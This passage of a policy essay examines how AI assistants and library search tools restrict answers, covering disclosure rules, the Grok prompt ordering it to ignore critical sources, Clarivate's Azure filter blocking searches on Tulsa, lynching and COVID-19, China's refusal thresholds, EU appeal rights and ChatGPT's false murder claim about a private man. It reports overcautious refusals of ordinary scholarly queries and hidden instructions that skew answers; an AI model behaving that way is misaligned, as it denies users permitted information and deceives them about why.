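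The Board accessed the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so the results may not match those in the companies' own chat apps. Several of the models were also about a year old, such as Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, well before the Fable models.

### What developers disclose

Testing from outside can narrow down the cause of a restriction, but a developer could often settle the question by publishing what it did. The European Union's AI Act moves toward this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

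Under the template, developers list the main public datasets, the broad types of licensed and other data, and the largest websites from which they collected text. For most developers, those websites are the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. This information helps readers learn what a model was trained on, but they can learn little from it about what a filter removed. Developers must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but not how they removed lawful material, such as the virology papers in *Deep Ignorance* or a history of My Lai with one obscene quotation.

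A list of domains would also be a poor guide to the state media in a corpus. Waight and colleagues found that only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, and the rest were copies elsewhere on the web. The researchers could find those copies only because CulturaX, like C4, is public, and they couldn't have done so from a summary of the corpus.

System prompts are much easier to publish, because they are short and in ordinary language. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, and anyone can compare one version with the next. But a published prompt covers only the developer's own app. It doesn't show the prompt that Clarivate writes for a library assistant, how the classifiers work or how the model was trained. Outsiders also have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

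A visible prompt can reveal which sources a chatbot has been instructed to ignore. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that its displayed reasoning referred to an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

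The articles were still in the search index, but a sentence in the prompt instructed the model to disregard them. To anyone who saw only the answers, this would have looked like an exclusion from the index. Once users could read the instruction, they knew that the restriction existed, what its rule was and where it had been applied. They still had to rely on xAI's explanation of why it was there. In May 2025, xAI blamed another unauthorised change after Grok kept bringing up racial politics in South Africa. Waight and colleagues cite that episode as an example of a developer's direct influence. The company then began to publish Grok's prompts, which makes such changes easier to spot but doesn't prevent them.

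The Oversight Board recommends that companies publish how they respond to government requests at every stage, from training to deployment. It also wants them to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and which country and restriction are involved.

How easily an operator can tell users about a restriction depends on the control point. A classifier makes a separate decision about each request, so its operator can record the decision and tell the user, much as EU law already requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they remove a post. A search operator can say that it has left out results, though naming them might defeat the purpose of a delisting. Notice is harder to give for a trained refusal, because the developer may not know which part of the training produced it. If a filter removed a document before training, the system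 does not apply the rule when it answers, so nothing triggers a notice. The developer would have to publish the filter and a searchable list of what it removed, so that a historian, for example, could look up their own work.

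## Collateral censorship and two blocked library searches

Historians could learn from a list of removed documents that a company had dropped their work, but not why the company went further than any law or customer required. One possible reason is collateral censorship, in which a company suppresses what other people say to protect itself. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) describes an arrangement of three parties, in which a state that wants to control what a speaker says threatens to punish the company that carries the speaker's words. Balkin, a law professor, cites a German law that requires social media companies to take down hate speech within 24 hours of a complaint.

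*Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) defines collateral censorship as a private intermediary's suppression of other people's speech to avoid liability for it. This definition doesn't depend on what the state wants, so an ordinary defamation law can cause collateral censorship even if the legislators had only authors in mind. Fear of losing a grant or a contract can have much the same effect without any lawsuit, so it makes sense to count that pressure too.

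### Telling it apart from errors and editing

Suppose an assistant never shows an article about My Lai. The company's editors may have read the article and thought it was bad, which is an editor's own choice. A classifier may have misclassified a description of violence as a call to violence, which is over-blocking by error. Or the company may have hidden the article for fear of annoying a government customer, which is collateral censorship. A student gets the same results in each case, so distinguishing the cases requires evidence about the company's reasons.

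The reasons can also overlap. A nervous company may set its classifier to block anything doubtful, and most of the articles this removes will look as if they were blocked by mistake.

Balkin explains that courts hold newspapers liable for what their reporters write, and even for the advertisements they print, on the assumption that a newspaper has a stake in defending what it publishes. A search engine or web host, by contrast, has no such stake in what millions of strangers write.

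An AI assistant fits neither description exactly, because it writes its own answers but takes much of the material from other people's work. Wu distinguishes speakers from intermediaries by their incentives, not by who composed the words, so a blogger who repeats a rumour counts as a speaker. The maker of a library assistant wants the tool as a whole to have a good reputation but gains almost nothing from one overview of My Lai. Its incentives in deciding whether to answer are therefore closer to a message board's than to a newspaper's.

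### Why intermediaries remove too much

Liability makes authors cautious too, but Wu argues that collateral censorship does a special harm because intermediaries suppress speech that its own author would have risked publishing. Authors write to build a reputation, warn others, take revenge or express themselves, and the company that carries their words gets none of these benefits. Any advertising income it earns hardly changes when one post disappears.

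The company also faces more risk than the author, who often knows the facts at first hand and can take time to collect evidence. The company has to judge a huge number of posts quickly. Wu gives the example of a finance message board whose operator fears defamation suits. The operator's safest policy is to remove every accusation of corporate misconduct, including true ones from whistleblowers.

Some invented figures illustrate how large the difference can be. Suppose a legal claim over a post would cost $10,000, whoever has to pay. Having the post online is worth $300 to the author, and the operator earns one cent from it.

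| Who decides | What keeping the post is worth | Highest risk of a claim worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Author | $300 | 3% |
| Operator | $0.01 | One in a million |
| Operator who would also lose $0.50 in business by removing it | $0.51 | About one in 20,000 |

When a post's risk is between one in a million and 3%, the author would publish it and the operator would remove it. Most of those posts would never have led to a claim.

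The U.S. Supreme Court used similar reasoning about bookshops in *Smith v. California* (1959). It struck down a local law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court said booksellers under such a law would stock only what they had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones.

A law can instead make an intermediary liable only after somebody complains. Wu doubts this solves the problem, because the cheapest response to a complaint is to remove the post without checking it. Anyone who dislikes a true statement could get it removed by complaining.

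### The objection from lost customers

Some advocates of intermediary liability reply that over-blocking also hurts the operator, since users leave and newspapers write unflattering stories. The last row of the table includes fifty cents of lost business, which makes the operator about 50 times more tolerant of risk but still far less tolerant than the author.

Wu accepts that market pressure might reduce the problem but doubts that it can eliminate it. Users may have no real alternative, switching may be a nuisance, and they often don't know what a company has removed. The last reason seems most important for search tools, because users are unlikely to leave a service over an article they don't know exists. Other scholars accept that intermediaries will remove too much but argue that the benefits of liability outweigh the loss. Their argument depends on how much lawful material is lost,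 which is hard to measure from outside.

### A health database that ignored "abortion"

POPLINE was the world's largest database on reproductive health. The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health ran it with money from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). American Libraries' *Librarians’ Outcry Returns “Abortion” to Federal Health Database* (2008) reports that it held more than 360,000 items. US law barred USAID from funding abortion advocacy, but the agency considered statistics and research on abortion acceptable.

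In early 2008 USAID found two articles in POPLINE from *A, the Abortion Magazine* that treated abortion as a human right, and it contacted the staff. *Database restricted "abortion" searches* (McKenna, 2008) quotes a USAID spokesperson as saying that the agency had only asked about the criteria for including the articles, and had not asked the staff to remove them or block the word. KPBS's *Magazine Led to Database's 'Abortion' Search Block* reports that another USAID representative said the agency did have problems with some of the material. The staff could reasonably have taken their funder's question as a warning.

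They removed the two articles and five others from the same issue. Then they added "abortion" to the database's list of stop words, words such as "the" that search software ignores. The other records on abortion stayed in the database, but a search for "abortion" alone returned nothing. American Libraries doesn't say how many records this affected. The block covered medical research and statistics as well as advocacy, so it went much further than the law.

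KPBS says the block began in late February, which would mean it lasted about five or six weeks, but McKenna says it lasted nearly two months.

Gloria Won, a medical librarian at the University of California, San Francisco, discovered the block on March 31 while updating a search she had run in January. The search now returned fewer results, although a growing database should normally return more. Won could notice this only because she had an earlier result to compare. She wrote to POPLINE, and its manager, Debra Dickson, replied the next day: "As a federally funded project, we decided this was best for now." Dickson suggested searching for "fertility control, postconception" or "pregnancy, unwanted" instead.

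Won and her supervisor, Gail Sorrough, alerted other medical librarians through an email list, and the story soon reached the national press. Michael Klag, the school's dean, learned of the block on Friday, April 4, and ordered the staff to lift it that day. The staff had never told the school's management about the block. After an investigation, Klag called it an overreaction and said the school had other ways to keep the database within USAID's guidelines. His order restored the search term, but neither McKenna nor American Libraries reports that the seven articles came back.

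The case fits the incentive argument well. The staff had little to gain from any one article and a grant to lose, and each step they took was broader than the last. It fits Balkin's definition less well, because USAID denied making any demand. Catholic News Agency's *“Abortion” keyword blocked from public health database after complaint from U.S. agency* reports that a USAID spokesperson blamed a misunderstanding. That could well be true, but *Who Do You Sue?*, a Hoover Institution essay on platforms and state power, warns that governments can cause the removal of lawful speech without intending to promote censorship.

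### Library searches for Tulsa, lynching and COVID-19

Clarivate's subsidiary Ex Libris launched Primo Research Assistant in September 2024 and a version for Summon, another of its discovery systems, in March 2025. Within a week of the second launch, librarians reported that the Summon version returned an error for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre". Both phrases refer to the 1921 attack in which a white mob destroyed a prosperous Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma.

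Jay Singley, who works in the library of a public high school for science and mathematics in North Carolina, tested the assistant more systematically in March and April. Singley (2025), in *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question*, lists 13 more searches that failed:

- six about genocide or war, including the Armenian and Rwandan genocides and the Gaza war
- three about lynching
- three about COVID-19, one of them simply "covid data"
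- "january 6", the date of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol

Singley also asked about *No Other Land*, an Oscar-winning documentary by Palestinian and Israeli directors. Searches for most of the directors' names produced the same error, and a search for one name produced guesses about the film, some of them wrong. Singley left open whether a filter caused the wrong answers or the index had little about the film.

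The audit is good evidence that the assistant blocked ordinary academic subjects, but it can't show how often, because Singley chose subjects likely to cause trouble and lists only the ones that failed. IGeLU's *Empower your Research and Discovery with Primo and Summon Research Assistants* (2025), a presentation for users of Ex Libris software, reports that the assistants handled over 90,000 searches a week across more than 600 institutions. If one in a thousand of those searches were blocked, that would be about 90 a week.

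Ex Libris first told librarians that its AI provider's safeguards had caused the errors. "It's not something the Primo or Summon applications control," the company wrote. It suggested trying different words, such as "tulsa black wall street", which uses a common name for the district. Librarians asked who the provider was, what its policies were, which other subjects it blocked and whether a library could change the settings. They still had no full answer when Singley's post appeared in July.

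Other librarians identified Microsoft as the filter's provider. *Guardrails don't fit with scholarship*, a post on a library website, quotes the librarian Aaron Tay, who first suspected the language model but then traced the failures to Microsoft's separate Azure filter. The first reply may have been accurate about the Primo and Summon software, but Clarivate, like Microsoft's other customers, could change the filter's settings and eventually did so.

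McKissock (2025), in *When AI Shadowbans Research*, reported on September 8 that new filter settings had resolved the problem. Clarivate says it chose the original settings for the launch of its first AI tools in May 2024 and found them too sensitive as more people used the tools. After the change, searches on genocide and civil rights history returned results, while requests for help building weapons remained blocked.

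The repair was incomplete. When Winona State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Research* tested the Primo assistant on September 24, "COVID-19" and "Gaza War" still produced errors, but "How many people have died of COVID 19?" and "War in Gaza" worked. Rewording a query doesn't change whether its subject is dangerous, so these failures look like filter mistakes, not a policy on Gaza. The COVID-19 failures are especially odd because none of the filter's four main categories obviously covers a disease.

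Other Azure customers have had similar trouble. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes blocks in a vaccination assistant that uses only government and public-health sources.

### How the two cases compare

| | POPLINE, 2008 | Clarivate's assistants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the decision | The database's staff | Microsoft built the filter, and Clarivate chose the settings |
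| Outside pressure | The funder asked about two articles | None that anyone has documented |
| Who knew | The staff, but not the dean | Ex Libris knew the general cause, but librarians had to work out the details |
| What users saw | Few or no results | An error message with no reason |
| What the operator advised | Use other words | Use other words |
| Time from first report to repair | Under a week | Roughly four to six months, with some failures remaining |

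Clarivate's filter mostly over-blocked by mistake. Nobody appears to have threatened the company over Tulsa, and it had no evident wish to keep historians from studying lynching. The incentive argument may still explain why the filter was so strict. A company that sells AI tools to universities would attract bad publicity if a tool helped a student build a weapon, whereas a student who gets an error message may never mention it. Clarivate says it filters because it has a duty to prevent harm and needs to follow regulations, but this is only indirect evidence of its motives in 2024.

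In both cases, the advice to rephrase was little help to the people who most needed it. A patient probably wouldn't think of "fertility control, postconception", though an expert might. Someone who has only just heard of the Tulsa massacre is unlikely to know the name Black Wall Street, and a search for the district may also bring up different articles. The advice also makes the blocks hard to defend, because they weren't protecting anyone from the articles if the operators were happy for users to find them with other words.

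POPLINE's block was easier to repair because Klag had authority over the staff, who only had to take a word off a list. Clarivate applies its filter to several products, so it tested the new settings on realistic traffic and introduced them gradually. This is a fair reason for some delay, since the filter also had to keep blocking weapons requests, but it doesn't explain why the company took so long to tell librarians which filter was involved.

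Bad publicity helped in both cases, so the objection about market pressure is partly right. But the pressure came from librarians, who knew what the searches should have found. Singley expected that a student who saw the error would change topic and tell nobody. Students also don't choose their library's software, although a library can leave the assistant switched off.

The pressure also depended on people noticing a problem. Clarivate's error message was unhelpful, but it showed that something had gone wrong. Won saw only a slightly shorter list of results, and she might have missed the block without her January search. An assistant that quietly left a few articles out of each overview would probably have lost no customers. The University of Aberdeen tells its students that guardrails filter out some topics, which should make them more likely to suspect a block when an answer is missing.

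### China's safety standard

Neither library case involved a direct order from a government. China, by contrast, gives AI companies numerical targets for what to remove and refuse. The current rules are in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration. It took effect on November 1, 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped to draft it. An earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, has the same main thresholds.

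| What the company checks | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | The company may not use it if over 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Training data after filtering | At least 96% acceptable in a manual check of 4,000 items, and 98% in an automated check of a tenth of the data |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates |
| The model's answers | At least 90% acceptable on 1,000 test questions |
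| Questions the model should refuse | It refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | It refuses no more than 5% of a sample of 300 |

"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content. Many countries restrict some of these, such as promoting terrorism or violating privacy. Others are political, such as harming the national image. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated a draft companion standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and notes that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

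The 5% limit can exclude a good deal of permitted material, because it applies to a whole source, such as a web domain. Suppose a history archive has 1,000 articles and the company considers 60 of them harmful to the national image. Those 60 make up 6% of the archive, which is over the limit, so the company may not use the other 940 either.

The keyword rule also favours removing too much. It requires at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks, including subversion and separatism, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the company is largely free to choose the other 7,500. The standard sets no maximum. A longer list will catch more harmless text, as the bad-word list did in the C4 training corpus. But an inspector who counts keywords will see only that the company has met the target.

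The limit on needless refusals is the only threshold that works in the other direction. Wu argues that collateral censorship is less of a concern when lawmakers design liability with the intermediary's incentives in mind, and this limit appears to do that. It requires the model to answer questions that a nervous company might prefer to avoid, since the question set has to cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

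However, a model could refuse every question on one subject and usually still pass, if the company included few questions on that subject. The set needs only 500 questions, with at least 20 on each subject. Exactly 20 questions about the political system would make up 4% of the set, or about 12 of the 300 questions in a sample, and the limit allows 15 refusals. If the model also refused 20 questions about history, it would probably fail.

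The company also writes the questions, and the 2024 version lets it carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It therefore has an incentive to fill the set with questions nobody would mind its model answering. Collateral censorship mostly affects doubtful cases, such as a factual question about a protest, and a company can leave these out of both sets. The main text of the 2025 standard requires a model to answer everything that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain forbidden content, but a test of easy questions can't show whether the model does so.

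The test also counts only refusals, so a model can pass by giving a useless answer, such as the stock passages that Naseh and colleagues usually got from DeepSeek's R1. The 2024 version tells companies to guide their models towards "positive" content. A government that wants people to hear its own view of Chinese history may well prefer a stock passage to a refusal.

The 2025 standard also makes the limit on refusals less binding. The 2024 version required the limit but only recommended a size for the keyword list. Both figures are now in an appendix "for reference", along with the 95% target for refusals. The 5% limit on sources and the 90% target for answers remain in the main text. CSET's translators think it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given how fast its AI companies release new models.

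Pan and Xu's tests offer some evidence of the limit's effect. DeepSeek still refused many of their political questions in 2025, when the earlier version was already in force, while the Chinese models as a group refused far fewer of the less sensitive questions. These results fit the idea that the limit discouraged needless refusals only on safe subjects, but the models might have answered the less sensitive questions anyway. A better test would use questions the company had not chosen and check whether the answers addressed them.

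## Contestability: who can challenge a restriction, and how

China's standard lets a company choose the questions for its own test, so a student who asked something else and got a refusal has no part in the process. To challenge a restriction, that student would need notice of it, reasons specific enough to dispute, a review by someone with the power to change the result, and a remedy that engineers can carry out at the control point where the restriction was applied.

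A justified challenge can fail if just one part of the process is missing. The librarians who reported Clarivate's blocked searches knew about the blocking, but they had no useful explanation for it and didn't know who could change the filter.

### Four people with different complaints

Suppose a library's assistant refuses the student's question about My Lai and never shows a historian's article on it. It also falsely tells someone that Peter Lund, the invented soldier, went to prison for murder. The student, the historian, Lund and the library all have grounds for complaint.

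| Challenger | How they find out | What they want | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | A refusal or an error message | An answer | The model's developer, or whoever sets the filter |
| Historian | Usually only by testing the assistant | The article in the results | The index operator, or a publisher that withheld permission |
| Lund | Somebody repeats the story to him | An end to the false claim | The model's developer |
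| Library | Its students complain | Different filter settings | The vendor or the cloud company |

The library has the most leverage because it can switch the assistant off or decline to renew the contract. The student and the historian have no contract with the vendor, and Lund may never have used the assistant.

These interests can also conflict. If Lund persuades the developer to block every answer that contains his name, the student loses a witness's account of the massacre. A procedure that lets only Lund make his case will therefore tend to restrict too much.

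### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has the most developed procedure for appeals of this kind. Its main route was designed with social media in mind and has three stages:

1. **Statement of reasons.** A service that removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends an account, must tell the user what it did, which rule it applied, whether software made the decision and how to appeal.
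2. **Internal complaint.** The user can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months. The platform may not leave the decision entirely to software.
3. **Dispute body.** The user can then go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, explains that these bodies must be free or charge only a nominal fee. Their rulings don't bind the platform, which must nevertheless engage with them in good faith.

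People whose reports of illegal content were rejected can use the same route, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Anyone can still go to court.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through internal complaints, and platforms reversed 30% of them. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate across all decisions is probably well below 30%. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, so appeals usually concern a company's rules rather than the law.

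The dispute bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes about six social media services in the year to March 2026, and about 12,400 were eligible (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
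| Removal of the user's content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove someone else's content | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

The Centre overruled the platform in 59% of the cases in which it saw the content. But in 72% of the Centre's decisions, the platform never supplied the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Users won about 88% of the time including defaults, but a default is not evidence that the platform was wrong. Decisions took 65 days on average.

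Users who win a challenge may also get no remedy. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok handled the content in line with the body's decision in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success. They still report that fewer than 7% of complainants against Meta got what they wanted.

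### Whether these rights cover chatbots

The Act's duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, which store information that users supply. Its rights to an internal complaint and a dispute body apply to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread this information to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, point out that search engines have no clear place in this scheme. They argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, partly because it stores users' prompts and offers GPTs, which are custom versions of the chatbot made by users.

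On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI assistant designated a "very large online search engine" (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 30, 2026.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the added duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and elections. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* also lists independent yearly audits and data access for vetted researchers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. None of these duties gives a student the right to appeal against a refused answer.

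It is also unsettled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it clearly covers search, but that ChatGPT often answers without searching. They think there is a case for including the chat function in the risk assessment as a related system. They also expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources. Researchers could use their access to data to show that ChatGPT systematically omits some publishers. That might eventually help the historian, but it would not restore a particular article.

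The duty to give reasons fits a refused answer poorly, because it concerns restrictions on what a user has supplied. A user whose custom GPT OpenAI removes from its catalogue has a much better argument than the student, who wanted text that ChatGPT had not yet written. It seems strained to argue that blocking a question restricts something the student supplied.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their obligations cautiously. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT, its search function and GPTs, says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through internal complaints. OpenAI received no orders from EU governments in 2025 to act against illegal content, so none of these decisions were responses to such orders. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the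 Act, and that Claude's training and classifiers also protect the rest.

Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about chatbots. Library assistants are even less likely than chatbots to fall under the Act's rules on search engines, which it defines as services that search "in principle, all websites". Primo Research Assistant searches an index of scholarly records, so it probably isn't a search engine under that definition.

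### What AI companies offer

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes the company's own appeal process. It lists actions OpenAI may take, such as closing an account, stopping a user from sharing something, hiding a GPT or blocking a search result. OpenAI "may notify" the affected user with reasons, and it reverses the action if an appeal succeeds. The list doesn't include refusals by the model, and a user who gets one can only reword the request or send feedback.

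Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). About one appeal in nine succeeded, but only 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. The low appeal rate doesn't show that the other users accepted the decision or that they were wrongly banned, because many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones. Bans rose about eightfold from 1.45 million in the previous half-year, which makes the quality of the appeal process considerably more important.

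A company can sometimes correct its mistakes faster than an appeal would. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts in error and restored access the same day, according to status notices copied by IsDown (2026). Not everyone seems to have benefited, as rvarella complained in *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after the fault. A reply acknowledged the fault and told affected users to open a support ticket. One forum thread can't show how common this was, but it illustrates how little a user can do with an unexplained rejection.

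Business customers have more control over blocked requests because they can change the settings of Microsoft's filter. Their users can't, so a student has to persuade the library, which has to persuade Clarivate.

Researchers in two fields can apply for wider access. OpenAI introduced a special access programme for life-science research with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Trusted Access for Cyber, for defensive security work, in February 2026. Access to Anthropic's Mythos also depends on an application. Unlike an appeal, these programmes require applicants to show that they can be trusted, and they leave the rule unchanged for everyone else, even if it is too broad.

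Vetted access is a sensible way to let a vaccine laboratory do its work without giving the same help to an anonymous stranger. But vetting favours people with an employer who can vouch for them, so an independent researcher or a student at a small college may have the same need and a weaker application. People outside biology and security, such as a historian whose questions about a massacre set off a violence filter, have no equivalent scheme to apply to.

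Most company appeals are for users, so they almost entirely leave out authors whose work is excluded and people described in an answer. Anthropic's appeal form for banned accounts, for instance, requires logging in with the banned account. OpenAI does have a form for people who want personal data removed from ChatGPT's answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*. The form's effectiveness depends on whether OpenAI can correct what the model says about a person.

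### False statements about real people

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not output the name "David Mayer" and stopped with an error instead. People soon found five more names that had the same effect. A news report copied in the AI Incident Database attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter that checked ChatGPT's output and ended the conversation, whatever the context. The names worked normally in OpenAI's developer API, so the restriction must have been in the ChatGPT application, not in the model's weights.

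At least one of the blocks seems to have followed a complaint. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that a reader noticed the block on "Brian Hood" in 2023, about a month after an Australian mayor of that name threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. Techdirt concludes that OpenAI hard-coded the blocks to avoid legal threats. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and that a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Deccan Herald reported that OpenAI fixed the problem with that name within the week, while the other names remained blocked.

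A filter of this kind matches the text of a name, which many people can share. Mayor Brian Hood may have wanted ChatGPT to stop making false claims about him, but the filter also stopped it from discussing his real work or anyone else with his name. The AI Incident Database lists unintended consequences for people who share a blocked name. A namesake who asked ChatGPT to edit a CV might have seen the conversation end without explanation, and would have had no decision to appeal because OpenAI had never made one about them.

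A narrower filter could look for a name together with a particular false claim. This would spare most namesakes, but somebody would have to list the claims in advance, and a model that invents a murder conviction for Lund in one answer may invent a fraud conviction in the next.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tried to get such errors corrected at the source. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, identified by Fortune (2024) as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate. According to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI responded to Schrems's request for a correction by saying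 that this was technically impossible, and offered instead to filter or block the information for certain prompts, which would withhold the date rather than correct it.

The Decoder reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said in 2024 that technical impossibility does not excuse a company from complying with the GDPR. This is reasonable as law, since a company could otherwise escape a duty by building a product that can't meet it, but it leaves open which weights an engineer should change to comply.

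noyb's second case was more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) states that nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. He contacted OpenAI and got a template reply.

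noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. If no document ever accused Holmen of murder, there is nothing to delete from the training data. The model probably combined some true details with the pattern of a crime report. Fine-tuning could make the story much less likely, but that would be suppression in Bogen and colleagues' sense.

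Holmen would also find it hard to check whether the order had worked. A few dozen good answers after retraining would prove very little. He would need about 3,000 in a row without a false accusation to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

ChatGPT can now search the web, and its answer about Holmen has changed. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports noyb's objection that the false information may remain inside the system. This matters because if OpenAI corrects an answer only in the ChatGPT application, as it did with the blocked names, another company's product built on the same model may still repeat the accusation. Holmen's neighbours would most likely just ask ChatGPT, so a correction at the output might still prevent most of the harm.

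Neither complaint had led to a decision when noyb last updated its case pages. In 12 of the 29 paragraphs of Holmen's complaint, noyb argued that Norway's authority should handle the case because the important decisions about ChatGPT are made in the United States. But by June 2025 the case had passed to the Irish regulator, since OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Dublin, and it was still pending in early 2026. The date-of-birth case also moved to Ireland, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed it as pending more than 18 months after the complaint.

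One resolved complaint shows what a person can get when they ask for their data from a training set. In June 2023 someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that it has no index for finding everything about one person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but it found no instance of this person's. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs.

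The Irish regulator closed the case in May 2025, nearly two years after the request. It treated the complaint as resolved because the person, who had earlier said they were dissatisfied, did not reply to its last letter. The promised filter doesn't affect models that OpenAI has already trained, and it will presumably miss passages that mention the person without the identifier, as the search would.

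### What an appeal could change at each control point

Even a fair and quick appeal can deliver only what the control point allows.

| Control point | What a successful appeal could change | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Later models learn from the material, or no longer do | The next training run, often months away |
| Trained refusal or unlearning | The model answers differently, for all users | Weeks or months |
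| Retrieval index | One document returns to the results or leaves them | The same day, if the index operator can decide alone |
| Runtime classifier | A threshold, a listed word or one customer's settings | Minutes for a setting, weeks for a retrained classifier |

The index is the only control point where an operator can resolve a single complaint, for example by restoring the historian's article, without affecting anything else. But the historian first has to find out which operator is responsible. Anthropic, for example, has a separate company supply Claude's search results and tells that company to block certain addresses, so either company could be responsible for a missing page. If a publisher withheld permission, neither company can restore the article.

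A classifier is the easiest place to make an exception for one person or organisation, so the vetted programmes can work without a new model. Correcting the classifier for everyone takes longer. Anthropic needed 19 days to repair Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, even though the repair was urgent. One user's complaint about a blocked question is unlikely to prompt an urgent repair, though the company could add the question to the examples for the classifier's next version.

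Trained refusals are harder to appeal because no one decided to refuse the student in particular. The developer can add the question to its training examples, but must then check that the model hasn't become too willing to answer other questions. An operator may be able to fix the problem sooner by changing the system prompt or switching to another model.

Supplying missing text through search can help the student, but it doesn't help someone who wants information removed from the training data. A developer can honour that request in its next model, but the old one may stay in use for years. If the old model's weights are public, nobody can make everyone who has downloaded them switch to the new one.
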